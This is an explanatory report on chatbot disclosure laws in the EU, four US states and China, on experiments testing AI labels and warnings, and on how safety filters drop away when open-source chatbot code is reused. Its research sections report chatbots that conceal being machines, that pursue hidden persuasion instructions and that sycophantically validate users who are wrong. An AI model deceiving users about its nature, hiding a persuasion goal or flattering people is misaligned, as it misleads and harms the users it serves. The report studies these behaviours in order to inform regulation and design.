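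The details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). These guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission approved the text in July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

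Providers can choose the form of the notice, but it has to be clear, easy to distinguish from its surroundings and there by the first interaction at the latest. That means each person's first interaction, so a group channel needs a notice for newcomers. The guidelines also list several forms that aren't enough on their own. Applied to a small chatbot, they would come out roughly like this:

| Notice | Enough on its own? |
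|---|---|
| "You're chatting with an AI system", next to the message box | Usually |
| "Ask your study assistant" | No, "assistant" could be a person |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No, it names a technology without explaining what the user is talking to |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No, it doesn't identify which ones |
| A paragraph in the terms of use or the project's documentation | No, users can easily miss it |
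| An invisible watermark in the text | No, users can't perceive it |

Many open-source projects document themselves carefully in a README file, the page that introduces the code, but the people who use the finished chatbot may never see it.

One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary for children and other vulnerable users, for AI companions, and where users could easily be misled, as with health or legal advice, but it doesn't specify how often. It also expects disclosure whenever a user asks whether they are talking to an AI or seems likely to be confused about it. A chatbot persona that claims to be human therefore breaks the rule even if there is a clear label on the screen.

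The Act has an exception for interactions that are obviously with AI, judged from the viewpoint of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". A code assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, and so do computer-controlled characters in a single-player game if their nature is clear to every player. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. A provider can't rely on the exception if the general public, including children or people with little experience of AI, can use the chatbot.

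Anyone who releases a complete chatbot under an open-source licence may still have to build in the notice. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes Article 2(12), which exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. The Commission does exempt people who publish only components, such as a model or a tool, that aren't AI systems themselves.

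Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €50,000 would face at most €1,500. A hobbyist without a business has no turnover, which seems to leave the €15 million limit in place. But any fine must be proportionate, and authorities have to consider factors such as the gravity of the breach and whether it was negligent or intentional.

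### Four American laws on companion chatbots

In the United States, most specific rules on chatbot notices are state laws. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, which could include passing off a chatbot as a person, but it does not specifically require a chatbot notice or set a reminder schedule.

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The notice duty is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the self-harm duty in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701*, and the penalties in the New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025).

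The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, uses a looser definition. It covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. That could describe many general-purpose chatbots not intended as companions. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects that it will remain unclear what counts as "sustained".

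Washington and Oregon passed their laws within about a week of each other in March 2026 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*), and both take effect in January 2027. *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) has nearly the same three-part definition as New York's law. For Washington's House Bill 2225, the table also draws on summaries by the law firms Mayer Brown (2026) and Hunton (*Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). The California column shows the law as the governor signed it in October 2025.

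| | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who operates or provides an AI companion | Anyone who makes a companion platform available in the state | Anyone who provides an AI companion chatbot | Anyone who controls a companion or makes one available in the state |
| First notice | At the start, but once a day is enough | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | At the start | If a reasonable person would think it human, and always for minors |
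| Reminders for adults | Every 3 hours | None | Every 3 hours | None |
| Reminders for minors | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours, with advice to take a break | Every hour | Every 3 hours, with advice to take a break |
| When the rules for minors apply | No separate rules | The operator knows the user's age group | The operator knows, or the chatbot is aimed at minors | The operator knows or has reason to believe |
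| Other protection for minors | None in these sections | Limits on sexual content | Limits on sexual content and manipulative engagement | The same, plus limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence |
| Self-harm | Detect it and refer the user to a crisis service | Prevent harmful content, refer the user, publish the protocol | Have a protocol for detecting it | Detect it, refer the user to 988, plan further help, publish the protocol |
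| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Users can sue for actual damages under the Consumer Protection Act | Injured users can sue on the same terms as in California |

Operators may send reminders more often than the laws require. The reminder rules in New York and Washington apply to every user, so an operator there can't avoid them by excluding teenagers. In California and Oregon, the duty to notify adults depends on whether a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. A clear, permanent label might prevent that mistake, but a character with a realistic photograph and invented childhood memories could make it more likely.

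Washington also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. An earlier version of the bill specified that this includes when a user asks whether it is human. Oregon has a similar rule, for minors only, that covers false statements about the chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data. Operators who rely on a persona to avoid such claims are therefore taking a legal risk as well as a technical one.

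A small project may find it hard to tell when the law treats it as knowing that a user is a minor. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* points out that Washington doesn't require operators to check ages, but also doesn't define knowledge. A user's mention of being in ninth grade might be enough, though it is unclear whether it would count if nobody had read the log. Oregon's phrase "has reason to believe" covers more than actual knowledge, so an operator there has more reason to act on such a remark.

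California and Oregon also require annual reports. From July 2027, operators in California must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. Oregon's operators must publish the same count online by the end of each year. Neither report may contain personal information. Operators can count referrals without keeping the messages. California also requires operators to tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

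### China's rules on human-like services

China has national rules for companion chatbots. Five government agencies published them on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*), and they came into force on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

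Under these rules, providers must tell every user directly that they are talking to AI, and must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. According to the legal journal Just Security, providers can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Other human-like services need a parent's consent for users under 14. Providers must also build a mode for minors with time limits, reminders of reality and alerts to guardians.

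The Chinese measures go further than the American laws by regulating the relationship between the user and the chatbot. They bar providers from catering to users so much that the users become dependent or their real relationships suffer. A notice alone can't satisfy that rule, because a chatbot can remind users every two hours that it is a machine and still encourage them to give up their friends.

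### A homework helper under these laws

In a hypothetical example, a teacher runs a homework helper for 14-year-olds. It explains fractions and comments on drafts, has no persona, and doesn't keep a conversation after the student closes the page.

New York's companion law doesn't cover the teacher's helper, because the helper has none of the three features in the definition. Oregon's law also excludes software that operates solely for education, and Washington's excludes narrowly tailored educational tools. California has no such exclusion, but a helper that can't sustain a relationship probably isn't a companion chatbot. The teacher would still have to check other state laws, because Mondaq's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* mentions broader chatbot laws in California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah that aren't aimed at companions.

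The answer could change if the teacher adds a name, a memory and an evening message asking how each student is feeling. The helper could then meet all three conditions in New York and Oregon, and it might no longer operate "solely" for education. In California, the memory and human-like manner would bring it closer to the definition even without the evening message.

In the EU, the notice duty can apply to the plain version too. The teacher can't rely on the exception for obvious cases, because the users are children. Suitable wording for both a permanent label and the first message would be "You're talking to a computer program called an AI. No person is writing the answers." Reminders will probably be needed too, though a short homework session might end before a second notice would make sense.

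### A companion character under these laws

Mara, another invented example, is a free companion character on a hobbyist's website. It remembers users' stories, asks about their day and flirts if they do. All four state laws would cover it, and so would Article 50 if the hobbyist offered it in the EU.

Suppose one user talks to her from 6 pm until half past midnight. The minimum reminders after the opening notice would be:

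| State | Adult | Known minor |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 9 pm, midnight | 9 pm, midnight |
| California | None | 9 pm, midnight |
| Washington | 9 pm, midnight | 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 pm, midnight |
| Oregon | None | 9 pm, midnight |

The hobbyist probably doesn't know where users live or how old they are. Sending everyone an hourly reminder with advice to take a break would satisfy all four schedules without having to ask. But the Commission warns that users can stop noticing notices they're used to, so the strictest schedule may not be best for them. A reasonable compromise is to remind everyone every three hours and switch a user to hourly reminders after any sign that they're a minor, though this leaves some risk in Washington if the hobbyist misses the sign.

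The reminders are easier to add than Oregon's protections for minors, which require changes to the persona and checks on the replies. Operators there must take reasonable measures to prevent simulated romantic interest, so Mara would have to stop flirting with minors. The same law restricts messages meant to arouse guilt when a minor wants to leave, so she couldn't answer a young user's goodbye by saying how lonely she will be. The hobbyist would also need a working self-harm protocol, because New York, California and Oregon all require one before users get access.

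The texts of the New York, California and Oregon laws don't exempt small, unpaid projects, because they set no minimum number of users or level of income. In New York, a missing notice could in theory cost $15,000 a day, or $450,000 over 30 days, although a court might impose far less. California's law sets $1,000 per violation but doesn't specify how to count violations. If a chatbot failed to show two reminders to each of ten injured teenagers, the total could be $10,000 if the court counts people or $20,000 if it counts reminders.

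### When one person publishes the code and another runs it

Suppose Ana wrote Mara's code and published it under an open-source licence, and Ben copied it, renamed the character and put it on his own website. Although Ben wrote none of the code, he is the operator under the New York, California and Oregon definitions because he provides the companion to users or makes it available to them. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims stresses that California's law affects more than the developers of chatbots.

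Ana's position is less certain. If she published only source code, which nobody can talk to until someone installs it and connects a model, she has a good argument that she hasn't made a companion available to any user. The argument is weaker if she offers an application that people can install and use immediately. New York's definition includes anyone who "provides" a companion, and Oregon's definition of a platform includes an application. If Ana also runs a public demonstration, she is its operator, even if it exists only to advertise the code.

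European law divides the roles differently. It places the chatbot notice on the *provider*, who develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, whether for money or free. A *deployer* uses a system under their own authority. Three versions of the story would probably come out as follows:

| What happens | Who must ensure the notice in the EU |
|---|---|
| Ana publishes only model weights or a filter | Not Ana, because she has supplied a component |
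| Ana releases a complete chatbot under her name, and Ben runs it unchanged | Ana, as provider |
| Ben retrains the chatbot and runs it under his own name | Ben, for his new system, while Ana remains responsible for hers |

The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A hobbyist with no commercial purpose may therefore not be making a chatbot available on the market, although running it as a service could still count as putting it into service. The exemption for personal, non-professional use covers only deployers, so it doesn't settle the question.

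The guidelines also don't directly address what happens if Ben keeps Ana's code but deletes the notice. They make a provider responsible for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider", which suggests that Ana wouldn't be responsible for Ben's deletion. To rely on that, she would want it to be clear from the published version that the notice was included and switched on.

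Ana's licence probably disclaims any warranty, as most open-source licences do. The disclaimer may protect her if Ben complains that the code is faulty, but it doesn't serve as notice to Ben's users that Mara is a machine, and it doesn't remove any statutory duty Ana or Ben has.

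## What experiments show about disclaimers

The hobbyist who runs Mara could send every notice on time and still not know whether the notices do users any good. That depends partly on what they are for. A notice might correct a false belief that the chatbot is human, make people less trusting of wrong answers, keep them from becoming emotionally dependent, or simply respect their right to know. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest, so each aim needs its own evidence:

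| Aim | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| Correct a false belief | Fewer people think they are talking to a person |
| Lower trust in wrong answers | People accept fewer wrong answers but still accept the right ones |
| Limit emotional dependence | Over several weeks, people rely less on the chatbot without becoming lonelier or more distressed |
| Respect a right to know | People see the notice and understand it, whatever they do next |

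Whether people have a right to know what they are talking to is partly a moral question. If they do, an operator owes them a disclaimer even when it doesn't change their behavior.

### Sales calls from a machine

The most striking evidence that disclosure changes behaviour comes from an experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), published in *Frontiers*. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. An earlier version of the paper, *Machines versus Humans*, reports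 that the result holds up after checks for customers who hung up or didn't respond.

The experiment recorded real purchases, which makes its result more convincing than a survey about what people would do. But we can't tell from purchases what customers believed about the caller. Many had probably taken it for a person, since the calls followed a tight script and gave them few chances to notice anything odd. Others may have suspected a machine and disliked having it confirmed.

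The customers also hadn't asked for the call, whereas somebody who opens a chatbot's web page usually knows roughly what to expect. The result therefore applies best to a bot that messages strangers or joins a group channel under a human name. The seller lost sales by disclosing, but those lost sales are also good evidence that people care whether they are talking to a machine, which supports telling them.

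### A label for people who already know

In July 2026, just before the EU's notice duty began to apply, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label in a live chat (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They asked 1,500 UK adults for their views on one of 60 policies, had them talk to a chatbot that argued for it, and then asked again. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

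One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner above and below the messages throughout the chat. For the remaining group, the card and banner also disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and the card quoted the main part of those instructions. Support for the policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose in all three groups:

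| Notice | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label with purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label made no useful difference. A null result may just mean that a study was too small, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. In their main analysis, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within those limits, which is positive evidence that the effect was negligible.

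The label had almost no false beliefs to correct, because 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Most people shown the label seem to have noticed it, since 97.8% said they remembered it. That figure is somewhat too high, because 29.5% of people who were never shown a label also said they remembered one. An operator who surveys users about a notice should also ask some users who didn't get it the same question.

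Disclosing the purpose halved the chatbot's influence. People who saw the disclosure also silently argued back more, and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice, so leaving early doesn't explain the weaker influence. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because the card gave the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal together. The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been persuasive, so a rise of 12.6 points isn't typical of every subject.

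This suggests that a small chatbot's label could also disclose how the chatbot has been told to influence users, which takes little effort to add. If a cycling club's chatbot is instructed to recruit members, the label could read "This AI has been told to encourage you to join." An open-source project can also publish its full instructions.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

A chatbot can influence people just by agreeing with them, even if no one is running an influence campaign. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter users and side with them even when they are wrong. This matters for a companion like Mara because users tell it about their quarrels.

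Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning protects people from the influence of sycophantic AI. They preregistered their predictions and analysis plan, recruited 2,800 people and analysed results from 2,610. Each participant had been through a real dispute like one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone or getting involved in somebody else's business. Participants discussed their dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified.

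Everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed:

- no banner
- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being

The table compares each banner with no banner. The numbers are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

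| What people rated | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
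| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The basic label had no measurable effect. The specific warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but none of the figures in the last two rows, which measure its influence on people's lives, is distinguishable from zero. Even the largest effect, −0.18, is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 57% of the people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw that warning did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

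The warnings also didn't reduce how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, while a warning affects only people's considered opinion of the chatbot. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than the data support. The researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. For people's belief that they were in the right, the 95% confidence interval for the flattery warning ran from −0.19 to 0.03, so a small benefit is still possible. For the intention to repair the relationship, the interval for the longest warning ran from −0.12 to 0.09, which rules out a benefit of 0.15 or more. The experiment had no group with a more balanced chatbot, so it can't show how much influence a warning could have removed. Ibrahim and colleagues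 rely on earlier studies for that.

Effects this small need large experiments. A standard formula gives the number of people per group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.15, n is about 700, the number Ibrahim and colleagues recruited for each banner. A hobbyist with 60 users has far too few to detect such a difference by comparing two versions of a label.

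The hobbyist's time is probably better spent changing the chatbot than working on its disclaimer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that models bring in other points of view, or ask questions before validating the user. The hobbyist can add a standing instruction such as "When a user describes a quarrel, ask how the other person would tell it." They can then test the chatbot with ten invented quarrels, telling each one once from either side, to see whether it still agrees with whoever is typing.

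### Do accuracy warnings stop people believing wrong answers?

Ibrahim and colleagues wonder whether the common label "may make mistakes" is just as weak, but they didn't test it. Testing it properly requires questions with known answers, so that the researcher can count how many wrong answers people accept.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did that kind of counting in *The Decision to Verify*, but varied the chatbot's manner instead of a warning. They showed 199 people six difficult questions along with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. For example, the chatbot might name Asian elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. People could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

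Some people still accepted wrong answers without checking, while others checked every time, even when they didn't need to. Whether people checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. People agreed more with wrong answers from a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, than with wrong answers from a neutral one. An operator who gives a homework helper a bubbly personality may therefore weaken its accuracy warning.

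Showing a warning to half of the participants would turn this design into a test of the warning. Two invented warnings show why the right answers matter as well:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50% | 90% |
| Warning A | 40% | 80% |
| Warning B | 35% | 88% |

Warning A made people more suspicious of everything, while Warning B helped them tell good answers from bad ones, which is much more useful to someone asking about a medicine.

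Todkar (2026) tested accuracy warnings in *The Transparency Trap*, but used written paragraphs and measured only ratings. Fifty-two people gave 378 ratings of short texts about finance, medicine or AI. Of these ratings, 99 were for texts without a disclaimer. The other texts had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top.

Todkar used texts with and without a disclaimer but reports only a combined average for trust, 3.94 out of 5. This average shows that people found the texts credible, but not whether the disclaimers lowered their trust, raised it or did neither.

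People also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one. The differences between placements weren't statistically significant. If people report a moderate influence from a disclaimer that isn't there, their ratings are a poor measure of a real one's effect.

The "trap" in the title comes from the participants' written comments. Some read the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that the AI seemed aware of its limits, which made them more confident in the information. This is plausible, because people often trust someone more for admitting a weakness. But Todkar doesn't count such comments, and the participants were mostly highly educated men. The study shows that a disclaimer makes some people more trusting, but not how many, or whether they outnumber the people who become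 more careful.

Operators who rely on the language model to add accuracy warnings may find that a new version adds them less often. They can check by asking the chatbot the same twenty health questions before and after each update and counting the replies that include a warning. If the count drops, they can use fixed code to add the warning instead.

### Notices people have seen before

People may stop noticing a message they see every day. Todkar suggests that this had already happened to the participants, because the average influence rating for the AI texts was 3.11 with the top banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 on a five-point scale is no evidence that it had, and the study didn't follow anyone through repeated use of a chatbot.

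The larger experiments don't show whether notices keep working with repeated use either, because participants in both Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study and Ibrahim and colleagues' study had only one conversation each. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that even the disclosure of purpose, the most effective notice in either experiment, may become less effective once people are used to it.

Their false-memory result is a better hint. Almost three in ten people remembered a label they had never been shown, perhaps because AI labels are now so common that people assume from habit that one was there. If so, a new user may give little attention to an operator's carefully worded banner.

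### The dispute over reminders

Several laws on companion chatbots nevertheless require reminders every one to three hours. Lawmakers reason that people will become less dependent on a companion if they keep in mind that it isn't human. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that chatbots in emotionally sensitive conversations should give frequent reminders instead of a one-time disclosure, and should also have other duties, such as sending people to human support when they show signs of risk. Repeating the notice is sensible for some users, because a person who is losing track of what is real may need to read it more than once.

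Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disputed the lawmakers' reasoning in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people become attached to chatbots despite already knowing that they aren't talking to a human. People also confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip at school or work. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder might deepen the dependence it is supposed to prevent.

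They also think reminders could cause pain, because someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel even more alone when told it isn't a person. They warn that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. One young person who died by suicide had written about wanting to join a chatbot, but a single case can't show what part, if any, a reminder would play.

If reminders fail because users already know the facts, it isn't obvious how they could also make users confide more or feel worse. The best explanation is that a reminder can change what a person is thinking about without teaching them anything. Most people know they will die, but few want a message about it every three hours. Yet if a reminder can upset people by bringing a known fact to mind, it might also get some of them to log off and phone a friend, as lawmakers hope.

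The evidence about confiding is also indirect. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026), a survey of 2,400 people about what they tell AI systems, suggests that deep self-disclosure may depend on more than how human the system seems. Because it surveyed people only once and relied on their own reports, it can't show that a reminder would make anyone disclose more.

In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. She calls for research on their wording and timing, not for abolishing them. The wording matters because New York's reminder must also tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which is much harsher for a lonely user than "You're chatting with an AI".

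### People who know and still depend on it

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations that 110 adults donated from the companion services Character.AI and Replika. The study excluded pure role-play because it doesn't reveal users' own feelings, and three to five people coded each of the remaining 114 transcripts.

One woman, P12 in the paper, talked to a character called Gackt about her boyfriend. She told it that she was sad to be venting to an AI, because it felt as though she had no one else. She still kept confiding in it and asking for advice, even though its replies were sometimes harsh. When a man who had just discovered his wife's affair got a question about his name in reply, he angrily demanded that the chatbot pretend to be human for once. Both knew they were talking to an AI and would have learned nothing new from a notice. P12's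 sadness also resembles the reaction that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear reminders will provoke.

Nguyen and colleagues found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the transcripts, but their fourteen behaviours include sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a real companion. They stress that such behaviour isn't harmful in itself. Emotional dependence, a narrower category in which people turned to the AI for comfort or support, appeared in 16 transcripts, or 14%.

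Harm connected to the chatbot, most often negative emotions or dependency, appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). Because the users chose to donate their chats, this percentage may not hold for companion users in general. The study also can't show that reliance caused the harm, since unhappy people may rely on chatbots more.

Nguyen and colleagues would have the chatbot intervene based on the pattern of the conversation instead of a timer. If a user keeps asking it to make personal decisions, it could ask for the user's own view first. If the user starts to treat it as their only support, it could encourage them to think of others. They would reserve reminders about the limits of an AI relationship for users who are repeatedly distressed about that relationship. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would also be most cautious in those same cases.

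A small project would struggle to detect these patterns. The researchers tested open language models as detectors on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and the best detector of emotional dependence had an F1 of 0.78. In the real conversations, only about 1.4% of users' messages showed emotional dependence. If the detector's precision and recall were both 78% in the test, its precision at the real rate would be about 17%, so about five in six interventions would respond to messages that didn't show dependence. Waiting for several flags in one conversation would help, but the operator would then be keeping a running record of users' intimate chats. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring can itself become surveillance.

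### What a trial of reminders would measure

A direct test would randomly assign companion users to get reminders or not, then follow them for weeks. Researchers have already run a trial of chatbot use on that scale. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment in which half of 12,365 French adults had personal conversations with AI chatbots over 28 days while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but at the end of the month they reported more loneliness and lower life satisfaction than the others, and spent less time with friends and family.

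That experiment didn't test a notice, but researchers could use the same measures to find out whether reminders reduce the harm, add to it or make no difference, especially if they reported results separately for people who were lonely at the start. Comparing New York's wording with a neutral one would be just as valuable. The researchers would need a plan for participants who became distressed, and enough participants to detect harm to a minority that an average could hide.

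An operator who now has to send reminders can still choose when to send them and most of the wording. The legal intervals are maximums, so a reminder due at 9 pm can be sent at 8:40, while the user is chatting about films. That would be better than waiting until 9 pm and interrupting an account of a bereavement. The reminder could read, "Mara is an AI character. You've been chatting for a while, so this might be a good time for a break." This gives the necessary fact without telling users that their feelings are foolish. In New York, the operator would also have to include the line about human emotion.

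## What happens to the safeguards after the code is released

Ana, who published Mara's code, can choose a good filter and sensible reminders for her own website, but Ben's copy has them only if he keeps them. He may remove the filter because it annoys his users. He could also lose it unintentionally if the filter is a second model that his laptop can't hold, or if it calls an outside service and Ana didn't publish her password for it.

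Xu and colleagues pointed out this weakness of separate filters in 2020, and wanted a chatbot that would reply safely with nothing attached.

### Safe replies in the training data

The simplest approach is to delete offensive examples from the training data. But users can still send offensive messages to a chatbot trained this way, and Xu and colleagues' models often copied the user's words, so they might copy an insult too. A 2015 study that the researchers cite found almost 30 times as much profanity in conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, as in conversations between people.

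In their "baked-in" method, Xu and colleagues kept the offensive messages and replaced only the replies. In one example, a user claims to hate everyone and asks if that's acceptable, and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The new reply suggests talking about Party City, a chain of party shops. They also controlled how often the training used altered examples, because rough web data could produce enough of them to crowd out ordinary conversation.

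The resulting chatbot was safer than the existing generative models it was compared with, and the version that changed the subject was about as popular as the original.

This safeguard suits Ben because it is part of the weights, so it comes with the download and takes up no extra memory. But the model can still learn any kind of offence that the classifier missed in the training data, and later training can weaken a model's learned safe behaviour. Few hobbyists could retrain a model on this scale, so Ana would more likely choose a model whose developers had already trained it to refuse harmful requests, and add a filter for what it misses.

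### Two demonstrations from 2023

In March 2023, a Stanford group put a chatbot named Alpaca online. The group had trained Meta's LLaMA 7B model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). OpenAI's moderation service filtered harmful content from the demo. The team also watermarked every reply so that others could detect, with some probability, that Alpaca had written it.

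The Alpaca team published the training data and recipe, and hoped to publish the weights once Meta agreed. The filter and the watermark covered only the hosted demo, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that neither would restrict people who ran the weights themselves or trained their own model. They also considered Alpaca unready for general use, because they hadn't designed adequate safety measures.

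Stanford researchers closed their chatbot's demo on 21 March, about a week after its launch, because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". They also felt that the demo had mostly served its purpose. The source code stayed public, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The closure removed the filtered version, but anyone with LLaMA's weights and about $100 for computing could still train an unfiltered one.

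The Vicuna Team (2023) released a larger chatbot on 30 March, with its code and weights. Here too, OpenAI's service filtered what users typed into the online demo, but the released weights did not include this filter. The service missed most of the demo's toxic prompts in the ToxicChat tests, so even the demo had limited protection.

The team warned that it hadn't optimised Vicuna enough to guarantee safety, and that the model might not identify itself accurately. Anyone who ran the weights therefore needed to add an AI disclosure as well as a filter. In later versions of FastChat, the program behind the demo, moderation runs automatically for some commercial models but is off by default for open ones. A pop-up with the terms of use is also off by default.

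### The end of Perspective API

A filter that depends on somebody else's server can stop working even if the project leaves its code intact. Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service owned by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with moving to another service and mentions only that similar tools exist. From January 2027, every chatbot that still calls Perspective will get an error instead of a score.

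Changes to Perspective caused trouble long before it closed. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 140 used it as a tool to measure online discussion, filter training data or evaluate language models, 83 compared it with other detectors, and 18 were critiques. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it couldn't announce all of them there.

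Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of this retraining in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023, they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which its creators had scored with Perspective in 2020. The original scores had labelled about 22,000 prompts toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, that number fell by 49% with the new scores, and only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public toxicity ranking, although the models' replies had not changed.

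Average toxicity scores fell by 34%. If one message's score fell by that much, from 0.70 to 0.46, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would stop flagging it. The operator, having changed nothing, would have no reason to check the filter.

Hartmann and colleagues also cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A chatbot's reply can easily be longer than that, and an operator who sent whole replies would have believed the service was checking the full text.

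Until the end of December, anyone still using Perspective can score a few hundred test messages with both Perspective and its replacement. The operator can then see which messages the new filter treats differently and choose a new threshold. Nobody will be able to produce new Perspective scores after December. Hartmann and colleagues have published existing scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, which are useful for comparison but can't replace a test on the chatbot's own messages.

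### OpenAI's free service

OpenAI's moderation service is an obvious replacement because it is also free, but free accounts have usage limits. For *omni-moderation-latest*, OpenAI lists these as 250 requests a minute, 5,000 requests a day and 10,000 tokens a minute. If messages came at a steady rate, the hypothetical chatbot with 10,000 messages a day would reach the daily limit by noon, or by 6 am if it also checked its replies.

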